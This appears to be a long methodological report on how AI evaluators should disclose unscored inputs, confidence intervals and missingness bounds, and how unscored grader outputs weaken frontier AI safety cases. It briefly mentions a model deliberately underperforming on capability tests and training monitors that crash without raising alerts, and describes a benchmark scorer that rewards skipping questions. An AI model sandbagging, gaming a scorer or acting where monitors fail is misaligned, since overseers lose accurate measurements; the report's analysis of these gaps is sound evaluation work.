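*What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits on interpreting the results, and any conflicts of interest. The disclosed limits should include statistical information on "uncertainty and unknowns in the measurement process". The post is on the Canadian government's website and comes from the AAIMES Network, an abbreviated name for the same international network.

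A careful evaluator could take that phrase as a request for the unscored count, because an input with no verdict is an unknown in the measurement process. But the post discusses confidence intervals, benchmarks that have become too easy, and graders that make systematic mistakes. It never mentions inputs without a verdict, so an evaluator who followed its examples would probably not think to count them.

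In the post's example of a confidence interval, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. This interval does not account for questions the grader failed on. It would be the same if the evaluator had started with 110 questions and the grader had failed on ten, but the pass rate on all 110 could then be anything from 75.5% (83/110) to 84.5% (93/110). Allowing for sampling error as well would widen that range to about 67% to 90%.

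The network also advises evaluators to withhold some details, including dangerous test material, ways around a model's safeguards, and test questions that developers might train on. This advice doesn't justify withholding the number of unscored inputs, because knowing that 100 grades were unreadable doesn't help anyone build a weapon or cheat on the test.

The post predicts that evaluators will use report templates more, and links to one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. CAISI also produced NIST AI 800-2, draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations. NIST released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) says the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark was meant to measure.

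Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the draft advises evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. Neither Smith nor the Princeton researchers mention a request for the number of unscored inputs, but both accounts are selective, so the draft could contain one.

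Item-level results could make a separate count of unscored inputs unnecessary if the evaluator includes the unscored rows. Readers can work out the scoring coverage from a file with 1,000 rows, 100 of them without a verdict, but a file with only the 900 scored rows looks like a complete audit of 900 inputs. Guidance that tells evaluators to "consider" publishing item-level results also leaves the practice optional.

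The Princeton researchers ask NIST to go further, for example by having evaluators report how much results vary between repeated runs and how severe the failures are. They don't ask for the unscored count, but one of their findings shows why it matters. When they removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, nearly every agent's score for predicting its own success improved. Removing the faulty tasks was sensible, but anyone comparing the new scores with earlier ones needs to know that tasks were removed and how many.

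NIST published a second draft, NIST AI 200-2, in August 2026, and *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) introduces it. The draft sets out a four-stage method for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) that helps an organisation build an assessment around its own goals. It covers everything from simple statistical models to AI agents. Because it deals with the design and conduct of a whole assessment, it is a less natural place than AI 800-2 for a rule about what to report beside a pass rate.

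The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI instead sets standards that the evidence must meet, including reproducibility. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science traces this standard to Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter. Although the standard doesn't require a count of unscored inputs, developers would struggle to meet it without explaining how they treated those inputs. Someone repeating the audit in the running example would need to know whether to expect a pass rate of 95.0% or 85.5%.

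### A reporting format without a field for unscored inputs

The most direct request for disclosure comes from a research paper, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which turns 730 recommendations from 52 papers on how to evaluate AI systems into a list of what an evaluation report should contain. One item is how the evaluator classified refusals, malformed outputs, partial answers and parser failures (cases where the software couldn't read an output). Another is complete run logs, including failures and retries. An evaluator who reported both would disclose how they treated unscored inputs and much of the evidence about why those inputs went unscored, though neither item explicitly includes the number of unscored inputs.

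Reuel and colleagues also built software that gathers published results into a common format, but the format doesn't incorporate this request. It has fields for the score, its standard error and its confidence interval, and for whether the rating scale has an "unknown" level. If the data come from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, another field records the number of samples in the dataset. No field records how many inputs were rated "unknown" or how many got no verdict.

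An evaluator could put the count of unscored inputs in a free-form field for additional details. That would help someone reading a single record, but software can't easily compare counts that every evaluator labels differently. Reuel and colleagues limited the format to items likely to appear in published material, because evaluators tend to ignore forms that give them extra work. That is a reasonable way to get a format adopted, but it means the format doesn't prompt evaluators to report anything they don't already publish.

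The collection also lacks much other information. It contains about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, which Reuel and colleagues grouped into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, and 95.6% lacked the maximum reply length. A low limit can cut off a reply before its final answer, which can leave the input unscored. Readers who don't know the limit can't judge how often this is likely to have happened.

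For 180 model-benchmark pairs, the collection has results from both the model's developer and an outsider. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

These figures probably overstate how much evaluators did not disclose. A blank field means the setting is missing from the collected record, and some records come from leaderboards, which may show little more than a score. The setting could still be in a paper or log that the software didn't read. The figures better reflect what someone can find in the combined public record. They also can't show how many evaluators reported an unscored count, because the format has no field for one.

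Missing details make it hard to explain why sources report different scores for the same model. The collection draws on seven sources for MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. It compares 172 models across sources, and the scores for 82 of them differ by more than five points. For example, qwq-32b scores 76.4 in one source and 12.0 in another. The sources may have scaled their scores differently or used different prompts, or one of them may have failed to read most of the model's answers and marked them wrong. A count of unreadable answers would confirm or rule out the last explanation.

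### What a few research papers disclose

Some recent papers give enough detail to reconstruct the missing verdicts. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests how well language models grade AI agents' use of software tools. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) tests an agent that answers questions about medicines. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compares two ways of detecting wrong solutions, asking a grader and reading signals from inside a model.

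The table below adds two papers from earlier sections. The five papers are a small sample, not a survey, and they are probably more open than most, since all of them discuss their missing results. None is a system card, the document in which a developer reports its own tests of a new model, so they are not evidence of what developers disclose.

| Paper | Items | Attempted | Scored | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
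| *AgentJudgeBench* | Assessments by six graders | 321,648 | About 311,150 | About 10,498 (3.3%) |
| *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* | Answers from the agent's "graph" mode | 3,772 | About 1,890 to 2,000 | About 1,770 to 1,890 (47% to 50%) |
| *Auditing the Judge* | Solutions by Llama 3.1 8B to a test set of maths problems | 100% | 89.3% | 10.7% |
| *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* | Responses assessed by one grader | 210 | 180 | 30 (14.3%) |
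| *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* | Safety questions | 6 | 4 | 2 (33.3%) |

The gap matters most in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*. The paper's main results exclude unreadable verdicts, following the convention in earlier work on language-model graders. The graders' score for the agent's graph mode therefore covers only about half of the answers. If 80% of the readable verdicts were favourable, about 40% of all answers would have a confirmed favourable verdict.

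An appendix recalculates the results with every unreadable verdict counted as "No". The agent still beats the other systems on the paper's overall index, but its best mode changes from graph to linear. Graph mode makes several claims in each answer, which the graders found harder to assess, while linear mode lost only 30% to 35% of its verdicts. The order of the two modes therefore depends on how unreadable verdicts are counted, which readers can't learn from the main table alone. The recalculation doesn't show that linear mode is more accurate, since nobody knows what the missing verdicts would have been.

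*Auditing the Judge* excludes solutions that reached a length limit before giving an answer. It reports that leaving them out raises Llama 3.1 8B's share of correct solutions on the training set from 62.9% to 68.8%. The paper explains that the model had usually failed to stop, rather than needing more room for a long solution, and that an evaluation of the whole system could count these cases as failures. It also acknowledges that the exclusion could shift its main comparison in either direction.

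*AgentJudgeBench* also gives a reason for its exclusions, but a less convincing one. Its researchers retried each missing verdict twice, recovered fewer than 5% of the persistent ones, and excluded the rest. They saw no reason to expect bias because the missing verdicts were spread evenly across difficulty levels and task types. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that the agents performed equally well on the items with and without a verdict. A verdict that stays missing after two retries is also unlikely to result from a temporary network fault, so something about the item may have caused the grader to fail.

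*AgentJudgeBench* removed other items before grading because the tested model had produced an empty or unreadable set of instructions, whereas Inspect's default policy would count a malformed reply as wrong. The 321,648 in the table excludes these items, so "attempted" means attempted by the graders. The paper publishes the number of usable records for each model beside the maximum possible, so readers can work out the total before this exclusion.

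Excluding data in two stages can make the gap in the data look smaller than it is. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* drops unreadable judgements, then drops any item with fewer than three readable ones. The second step removed 204 of the 5,250 combinations of item and setting. Of these, 119 came from the smallest model in a single setting, which left only 79 of 150 items on one benchmark and 52 of 100 on another. The paper reports both exclusions, so readers can see that this model's results in that setting describe only about half of the items.

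Of these papers, *JudgeSense* has the fullest disclosure. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether rewording a grader's instructions changes its verdicts, and they print the number of scored pairs beside every figure. They count the pairs in which the grader refused both wordings separately from those in which it refused only one. When some graders refused, the paper repeats the comparison using only the items that every grader answered, and also gives a figure that counts each refusal as a disagreement. It also warns that different companies' models signal a refusal in different ways, so software that recognises only one company's signal would report no refusals for the others.

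### Verdicts that the software forces

Some audits have no unscored inputs because their method always produces a verdict. To save money, some auditors compare the probabilities the grader assigns to the permitted answers, such as "A" and "B", as its first token, instead of having it write a reply. They take the more likely answer as the verdict, so scoring coverage is 100% even if the grader would have started its reply with something else.

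*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) measured how often graders would have started their response with a permitted answer. This "compliance rate" ranged from 50.6% to 100% depending on the conditions, and changing two characters in the answer format moved it by 17 percentage points. At the low end, almost half of the verdicts came from cases where the grader would have started with something else. When the first token did look like a verdict, it differed from the grader's final verdict in up to 5.5% of cases.

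The paper recommends that auditors report the compliance rate, the method they used to read the verdict and the answer format. Measuring the rate takes one short run of the grader per comparison and no human labels. The paper claims that published evaluations omit these disclosures. That seems too sweeping for the whole field, since *JudgeSense* and others report similar rates for written verdicts. But a count of unscored inputs would not reveal the gap the paper identifies, because a reader who saw "0 unscored" would have no reason to ask how the software got its verdicts.

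### Leaving the detail to the logs

There are good reasons to keep most of this information out of the main report. A log can give the cause of every missing verdict, which no summary has room for. Many readers also don't want the detail. All the policy specialists whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed said people in their field have little time for technical material and so need clear conclusions.

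*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) shows how a paper can report missing results. It describes about 129,000 calls to graders and includes a table of the number of results for each grader under each of eight conditions. According to the text, two Gemini models are missing about 2% of their results in three conditions because the provider limited the number of requests and the retries ran out. A billing problem interrupted a block of results from a third model, and a later run filled the gap. The researchers published the retry records and parse failures for individual items separately, which keeps the paper short and still lets sceptical readers check its account.

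*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* also has public data, with a row for each of the 210 responses and blanks where the grader's output was unreadable. The grader's output was readable for 180 responses, which gives 1,800 judgements at ten per response. About 85 of these were wrong, for the paper's error rate of 4.72%. If the 300 missing judgements are also counted as errors, the total is about 385 out of 2,100, or 18.3%. Anyone can use the public data to repeat this calculation or try a different assumption.

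None of this helps when the logs are private. The network's guide recommends only that evaluators retain them, and its post on disclosure suggests sharing sensitive material with governments and other trusted organisations instead of the public. A regulator who receives the logs can reconstruct the missing verdicts, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a chatbot can't see the unscored count if it's only in a private log.

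People with access to an audit's records may still not check them for refusals. The original results in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* left out the grader's refusals, but the underlying records showed them, so the correction required no new tests or changes to the data. The published tables now give the number of scored questions beside each average, and a separate section gives the number of grader refusals for each model.

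## What does an unscored share do to a safety case?

Many safety cases make claims about rare events, and a small unscored share can undermine those claims even if it would hardly change an ordinary pass rate. For example, a safety case might argue that harmful outputs occur in fewer than 0.1% of cases because an audit of 3,000 inputs found none.

### From an audit result to a safety claim

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, such as "this model can't help an amateur attack a power grid". Evidence is a test result, a document or an expert's opinion. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

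One common type of argument, substitution, replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing that is easier to test. For example, a developer might argue that a model is bad at finding security flaws in real software because it failed a set of test tasks. This works only if the tasks resemble real software, so the developer attaches that assumption to the argument as a "side-claim". The notation also has "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might fail.

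The short argument also makes a substitution, because its claim covers everything the system will output in use but its evidence covers only 3,000 replies in an audit. A developer can't avoid this problem by claiming only that the audit was thorough. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case must be about outcomes, not the quality of the testing process, and it must "clearly state its assumptions".

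Published sketches of safety cases also depend on failure rates. Three of the four main claims in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) are about how often the system makes mistakes. A developer has to argue that training keeps mistakes below a stated fraction of cases, that the rate won't drift past a second limit during deployment, and that the system can't cause unacceptable outcomes at that rate. The first limit comes from a theoretical argument about training, not from an audit, but anyone who checked it with an automated audit would have to decide how to treat inputs the audit couldn't score.

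### What no failures in 3,000 inputs can show

An audit that finds no harmful outputs doesn't show that the true rate is zero, because the system may produce them too rarely for the sample to include one. Suppose the true rate is *p* and the audit has *n* independent inputs. Each reply has a 1 − *p* chance of being harmless, so the chance that all of them are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

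(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 inputs it gives 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, the audit would have had less than a 5% chance of finding nothing.

This limit puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side because a developer who claims that harm is rare needs only an upper limit. The two-sided intervals in earlier sections put 2.5% on each side, which would make the limit 3.7/*n*, or about 0.12%.

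The inputs also have to be independent. If the auditor wrote 300 questions and reworded each one ten times, and the system treats all ten versions alike, the audit has in effect tested 300 inputs, and the limit is about 1%.

### Adding 60 unscored inputs

Now suppose the audit had 3,060 inputs, and the grader returned no verdict on 60 of them. The other 3,000 all passed, so the developer can still write that the audit found no harmful outputs. But if all 60 unscored replies were harmful, the failure rate would be 60/3,060, or about 2%, roughly twenty times the claimed limit. Allowing for sampling error raises the worst-case limit to about 2.4%.

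If *f* is the failure rate among the scored inputs and *u* is again the unscored share, the worst-case failure rate is:

(1 − *u*) × *f* + *u*

This can't be lower than *u*, even if *f* is zero. Without further evidence about the unscored inputs, an audit therefore can't rule out a failure rate as high as their share. As with the missingness bounds, a larger audit doesn't help if the same share goes unscored:

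| Scored, with no failures | Unscored | Upper limit from the scored inputs alone | Worst-case failure rate in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 60 | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 30,000 | 600 | 0.01% | 2.0% |
| 300,000 | 6,000 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

In the last row, the worst-case rate is about 2,000 times the limit that the developer would calculate from the scored inputs.

An unscored share weakens claims about rare failures the most. If a system fails on 5% of its scored inputs and 2% of all inputs are unscored, the worst-case failure rate is 6.9%, which most buyers would treat much like 5%. But if it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 scored inputs, the same unscored 2% raises the worst-case rate to about one in 50.

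One harmful reply among 3,060, rather than 60, is enough to defeat the claim, because it raises the 95% upper limit to about 0.15%. The developer would need about 4,740 inputs, with only that one failure, to bring the limit back down to 0.1%.

### Where the assumption belongs in the argument

The short argument goes from evidence to claim in several steps, and each one needs its own side-claim:

| Step | What the developer has to assume | Possible evidence |
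|---|---|---|
| From "the grader passed it" to "it was harmless" | The grader recognises harmful replies | A comparison with human verdicts |
| From 3,000 scored replies to all 3,060 | The unscored replies are harmful no more often than the scored ones | The causes of the gaps, or new verdicts on those replies |
| From 3,060 inputs to all inputs of that kind | The inputs are an independent random sample | The sampling method |
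| From the audit to real use | Users will send similar inputs | Records of how people use the system |

The second step is easy to miss because "the audit found none" is true with or without the 60 unscored inputs. Writing the step down as a side-claim lets a reviewer challenge it. The obvious defeater is that the grader may have failed to score the replies to those inputs because the replies were harmful.

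Goemans and colleagues leave some side-claims without supporting evidence. For example, they divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. The claim that these two groups cover every attack needs no evidence, because any attack that isn't conventional is novel. The assumption about unscored inputs isn't true by definition, so it needs evidence.

The reason a reply went unscored can help the auditor judge how likely it is to be a failure. Suppose the logs show that 45 of the 60 unscored replies never reached the grader because the network failed. Their content is unlikely to have caused the fault, and the auditor can send the saved replies to the grader again. If all 45 pass, the worst-case failure rate in the audit falls from 2.0% to 15/3,060, or 0.5%. The grader may have refused to score the other 15, so the auditor has more reason to worry about those.

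The auditor can also test the grader on replies already known to be harmful. Let *q* be the share of these that the grader marks as failures. The rest either get no verdict or pass by mistake. In the audit, none of the 3,060 replies was both harmful and marked as a failure, so the rule of three puts the rate of such replies below 3/3,060, or 0.098%. That rate is the true rate of harmful replies multiplied by *q*, which gives:

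upper limit on harmful replies ≈ 0.098% / *q*

The limit is about 0.11% if the grader catches 90% of the known harmful replies, and about 0.2% if it catches half. In the AfriGuard trial described earlier, Claude Fable 5 returned no judgement on 62.9% of unsafe English prompts. If a grader failed to score harmful replies at that rate and caught all the others, the limit would be about 0.26%.

This limit is lower than the worst-case 2.4% as long as the grader catches more than about 4% of harmful replies. However, it also assumes that the harmful replies in the test resemble the ones the system would produce. An auditor who used only short, blatant examples would probably overestimate *q*. The estimate of *q* also has sampling error, so a cautious auditor would use the lower end of its confidence interval.

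### "No finding" and "uninformative"

An audit can find no failures because there were few to find or because it had little chance of finding any. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) separates these cases for content moderation, where software removes posts that break a platform's rules.

When a user successfully appeals a removal, the platform accepts that the removal was wrong, so the number of successful appeals is a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, has promised that no more than 3% of removals will be wrong, and reverses 47,000 of them. At least 4.7% were wrong, so the platform missed its target, unless more than 36.2% of the reversals were themselves mistakes or goodwill gestures.

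Few successful appeals don't show that the platform met its target, because many people never appeal. In some cases the check couldn't have detected a problem at all. If users could appeal against only 2% of the removals, reversals could never exceed 2%, and the check would stay below the 3% limit even if every removal was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use three outcomes:

- A "finding" means that the records contradict the target.
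- "No finding" means that the check could have detected a breach and didn't.
- "Uninformative" means that the check had too little reach to detect one.

They want platforms to set the boundary between the last two before anyone extracts the data, so that a platform can't choose the label after seeing a disappointing result. They don't propose one, and the paper is purely theoretical, so nobody yet knows how often real platforms' results would be uninformative. All three authors work at Meta, which runs platforms of the kind the method would apply to.

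The distinction is useful for an audit with no failures, especially when its unscored inputs are concentrated in one category. Suppose 45 of the 3,060 inputs are about weapons, and the grader refused to score 40 of those. The audit found no harmful replies among the five it scored, but with so few inputs, the exact version of the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 45% on the rate of harmful replies about weapons. "No finding" fairly describes most of the audit, but the result for weapons is uninformative. An overall figure of "no failures in 3,000" would hide this, and weapons may be the category that the safety case most needs to cover.

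### A sound certificate that covers nothing

A safety check can also pass because it applies to nothing. Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, found this in software that decides who may open which files. In the systems they study, a machine-learning model makes most decisions, and a small trusted program called a shield blocks any request that matches a list of forbidden cases. A person usually writes that list from the organisation's policy.

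An entry on the list is "sound" if it never blocks a request that the policy allows. Sarghaleh and Hazrati had three language models write entries from the plain-language descriptions of five public policies, then checked each entry against every possible request. Of the 113 entries, 12 matched no request, so they blocked nothing and passed the soundness check.

One policy, for example, restricts what "registered private receivers" may do. All 16 private receivers in the data are unregistered, so the entries that the three models wrote for this rule have no effect. An administrator who saw only the certificate would think the shield was enforcing the restriction. Sarghaleh and Hazrati therefore recommend publishing the soundness result with a coverage figure, here the number of requests an entry applies to.

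The claim "The audit found no harmful outputs" would be true even if the grader had crashed on every input. It becomes evidence only when the reader knows how many replies the grader scored and whether it could have scored a harmful one.

The access-control study also shows how easily a sample can miss a rare fault. Suppose an entry wrongly blocks 400 of 600,000 possible requests. A random sample of 1,000 requests would miss all 400 about half the time. By the rule of three, a sample needs about 4,500 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Sarghaleh and Hazrati instead check all 600,000, which takes less than a second on an old laptop. Nobody can do that for a chatbot, because there is no complete list of the questions people might ask.

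### What safety-case templates do about missing evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes templates as reusable blueprints for building a safety case in a particular area. An omission in a template can therefore carry over into every safety case built from it.

Developers can use the template from Goemans and colleagues to argue that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. The developer gives the model a set of hacking tasks and shows that it scored no higher than a threshold, such as the score of a trainee in computer security. Further evidence, such as an independent review, is meant to rule out material errors in running the test or interpreting its results. The template also calls for independent reviewers to see transcripts of individual runs, which could reveal attempts that crashed.

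The main argument, however, has no separate claim about attempts that ended without a verdict. It covers two reasons a score might understate the model's abilities: the testers didn't try hard enough to bring them out, or the model deliberately underperformed. The score would also understate them if the software recorded a crashed attempt as a failure. Testers are supposed to keep improving the setup until they see no more spurious failures, which should prevent many crashes, but that instruction applies to the practice tasks they use while preparing the test.

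The missing side-claim is that the attempts without a verdict could not have raised the score above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20 tasks out of 100, and the model solved 12. If five other attempts crashed, the model could have solved at most 17, and the argument holds. If ten crashed, it could have solved up to 22, so the developer needs to rerun some of them.

Anthropic deals with a related kind of uncertainty in its sketches of future safety cases. In these sketches, a hypothetical model has triggered a test for a dangerous capability, so the developer can't rule out the capability, although the model may lack it. This uncertainty counts against the developer, which then has to find another way to argue that the model is safe.

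OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, covers an earlier stage, training. It calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star" because AI systems are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. The guidelines don't cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, which also reports that developers should store transcripts of agents' work so that nobody can alter them. An investigator could use those transcripts to re-examine actions that a monitor had failed to judge.

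The guidelines also cover one kind of missing answer. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the training run should pause automatically, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. OpenAI had already adopted something similar in August. Staff are expected to pause the activity behind a serious alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

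Both rules cautiously treat an unresolved alert as real, but they apply only after a monitor has raised an alert. If the monitor crashes or returns unreadable output, there may be no alert to resolve, and the training run could continue as if the monitor had found nothing wrong. A developer would need a separate rule for actions that the monitor never assessed.

### Would worst-case limits defeat every safety case?

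In most large audits, graders fail to score at least a few inputs. If developers had to count every unscored input as a failure, hardly any could claim a failure rate below 0.1%, and safety cases for AI might seem impossible.

The developer can often improve on the worst case with little work. Suppose a person scores a random 30 of the 60 unscored replies and finds none of them harmful. A harmful reply that the grader couldn't score now has a 50% chance of being among those the person read. Using the earlier formula with *q* = 0.5, the upper limit is 0.098%/0.5, or about 0.2%, down from 2.4%. If the person reads all 60, which would take perhaps a day, and finds nothing harmful, the limit is just under 0.1% and the original claim holds. This assumes that the person and the grader both recognise harmful replies when they can score them.

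If nobody can score the missing replies, for example because the logs are gone, the developer can make a weaker claim, such as "harmful outputs occur in fewer than 2.4% of cases". That claim might be enough for a tool that suggests recipes, but not for one that answers questions about drug doses.

Another option is to add a second safeguard, such as a filter that checks each reply before the user sees it. If the filter stops 96% of harmful replies, the worst-case limit on those that reach a user falls from 2.4% to just under 0.1%. The claim is now about how often users receive harmful replies, which is often what matters, rather than how often the system produces them. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's protections as several layers that "reduce dependence on any single safeguard".

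The multiplication works only if the filter does equally well on the replies that the grader couldn't score. If the filter and the grader use the same language model, they may fail on the same replies, such as very long ones or those in a language the model handles badly. A filter that stopped 96% of harmful replies in general, but only half of the harmful replies that the grader couldn't score, would leave a worst-case limit of 1.2%. Before relying on the filter, the developer should test it on harmful replies that the grader is known to have failed to score.

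## Which figures should accompany a pass rate?

A reader who wants to rely on a pass rate needs enough counts to recalculate it under a different rule. For the running example, one sentence in the summary can carry the essentials:

> The system passed 855 of the 900 inputs that received a verdict (95.0%; 95% Wilson interval 93.4% to 96.2%). Another 100 inputs received no verdict, so the pass rate for all 1,000 applicable inputs lies between 85.5% and 95.5%.

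The body of the report needs a small table. To fill it in, suppose the auditor planned 1,050 health questions, of which 800 were about adults, 200 were about children and 50 were not applicable. On the first attempt, 55 of the applicable questions crashed. The auditor reran each one once, and 15 then got a verdict.

| Figure | Running example |
|---|---|
| Inputs planned and attempted | 1,050 planned, 1,050 attempted |
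| Applicable | 1,000 (50 not applicable under the written rule) |
| Scored | 900 of 1,000 applicable inputs (scoring coverage 90.0%) |
| Passed and failed | 855 passed, 45 failed |
| Unscored, by cause | 60 unreadable grades, 40 crashes |
| Retries | 55 inputs rerun once after a crash, of which 15 got a verdict |
| Rule for unscored inputs | Left out of the observed pass rate; rule dated before the first run |
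| Observed pass rate | 855/900 = 95.0% (95% Wilson interval 93.4% to 96.2%) |
| Missingness bounds | 85.5% to 95.5% of applicable inputs |
| Coverage by subgroup | Adults 780/800 (97.5%), children 120/200 (60.0%) |

### The error that each figure prevents

Reporting the number of planned inputs alongside the pass rate shows whether any are missing. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a benchmark's official scoring program that penalises a wrong prediction but drops a question from the denominator if the system submitted no prediction for it. A system would therefore gain by skipping every question it was unsure of. The paper's revised program starts from the full list of questions and scores a missing prediction as zero, which changes the scores only of systems with missing predictions.

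The attempted count can be lower than the planned count, for instance when the money runs out halfway through. The applicable count shows how many inputs the auditor set aside by rule. Giving passes and failures as counts keeps readers from assuming that all 145 inputs without a pass failed.

Breaking down missing results by cause lets readers see whether the models were responsible, which a total alone would not. Epstein accounts for all 38 of his: 28 came from outdated text in his own test material, six were replies that his software couldn't parse, three were timeouts, and one was a request that a provider rejected. Only the six unreadable replies are clearly the models' doing, and he kept those as they were instead of asking the models again.

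Without a count of retries, a result from a second attempt looks like one from the first. The rule for retries matters as much as the count, because an auditor who can choose when to rerun an input and which result to keep can favor the result they want. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) limits a similar choice in air-quality monitoring. An operator who misses a scheduled measurement of fine particles must make it up before the next required sampling day or exactly one week after the missed one, so they can't wait for a day with clean air.

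The confidence interval shows readers that 95.0% is an estimate. The report should name the method used to calculate it, because different methods can give different intervals. For 855 passes out of 900, the standard textbook formula gives 93.6% to 96.4%, close to Wilson's interval. For 20 passes out of 20, the textbook formula gives 100% to 100%, while Wilson's method gives 83.9% to 100%.

Missingness bounds are necessary because losing evidence can move a score in either direction. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that make long videos, multiplies a video's completeness by its quality. A video with 0.8 for completeness and 0.8 on both available quality measures gets 64 out of 100. If no quality measure is available, the score is based on completeness alone and rises to 80. The benchmark labels that score "completeness-only", and the paper calls it essential to report which evidence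 was present. Someone who saw only the two scores would think the video with 80 was better, although its quality had not been measured.

An overall coverage of 90% can hide a subgroup with much lower coverage. Suppose an audit includes 200 questions about children, of which 120 were scored and 99 passed. The pass rate among scored questions is 82.5%, but the rate for all 200 could be anywhere from 49.5% to 89.5% because the other 80 have no verdict. A hospital that bought the chatbot for its children's ward would need that range much more than the overall one.

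According to the National Assessment Governing Board, an earlier version of US school law required at least 95% of each specified subgroup of students to take the state tests. A school therefore couldn't meet the requirement by testing 95% of its students overall if it left out most of those with disabilities. The U.S. Code also exempts states from publishing results for a subgroup too small to give statistically reliable information. An auditor with only a handful of inputs in a subgroup can likewise give the counts and make no claim about the subgroup.

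An auditor needs this detail only for subgroups that are the subject of a claim, such as "the system is suitable for questions about children".

### "Coverage" of what?

The table gives coverage as "900 of 1,000 applicable inputs" because a percentage alone doesn't show what the auditor counted. Kwon's *We Fixed the Scorer First* shows how easily such percentages can mislead. Kwon compared several ways of using AI to review code and first reported that an outside tool had much higher coverage than one of Kwon's own pipelines, at 87/94 (92.6%) versus 122/178 (68.5%). A significance test gave *p* < 0.001, meaning that a gap this large would be very unlikely if the true rates were equal.

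Both denominators count claims that the reviewing software made about the code. The numerator 87 counts claims on which a separate scoring model reached a definite verdict, while the numerator 122 counts claims that the pipeline's own verification stage had either confirmed or dropped. The outside tool never went through that stage, so it has no figure comparable to the 122.

The scoring model assessed both sets of claims and reached a verdict on 177 of the pipeline's 178 (99.4%), so the pipeline has the higher coverage by that measure. Kwon withdrew the test but doesn't claim the opposite result. A significance test uses only the counts, so it can't show that they measure different things. A reader could have seen the mistake before anyone ran the test if the numerators had been described in words.

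A success rate also depends on whether the denominator includes runs that produced no output. The outside tool found the planted fault in nine of its 24 runs, but seven of the 24 produced no output. Its success rate is therefore 9/24 (37.5%) with the empty runs included or 9/17 (52.9%) without them. The pipeline's rate of 18/24 (75.0%) is twice the first figure but only about 1.4 times the second.

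*APTInvestBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that investigate cyberattacks, exports results that identify the cases in each denominator and show "N/A" for any ratio whose denominator is zero. An audit report can usually identify a denominator in a few words, such as "scoring coverage: applicable inputs with a pass or fail, divided by all applicable inputs".

### Fixing the rules before the results

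The table also records when the auditor set the rule for unscored inputs, because someone who already knows the results can see which rule gives the best pass rate. Part of *DRAFT-Bench* (Pan and Wang, 2026) tests whether AI agents ask a client the right questions before starting a design job. An agent succeeds if it obtains at least 80% of the missing details, including every critical one, within eight replies from a simulated client. The test used 20 scenarios, and three of Claude Opus 5.5's runs failed because of faults in the test software or a subscription limit.

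The original analysis left those three out. After seeing the results, Pan and Wang adopted an amendment that uses the first rerun of each. Two of these reruns succeeded. The agent succeeded on the remaining scenario only in a later rerun, which the amendment doesn't use. The table shows the result under each choice. Pan and Wang publish the figures in the first and third rows, and the other two follow from their counts.

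| Treatment of the three interrupted runs | Claude Opus 5.5's success rate |
|---|---|
| Leave them out (original analysis) | 16/17 = 94.1% |
| Count them as failures | 16/20 = 80.0% |
| Use the first rerun (amendment) | 18/20 = 90.0% |
| Use any successful rerun | 19/20 = 95.0% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 17 of the 20 scenarios, or 85.0%. That puts it ahead of Claude if the interrupted runs count as failures, and behind under the other three ways of counting them. With only 20 scenarios, the difference means little. Astra did better on a further set of 19.

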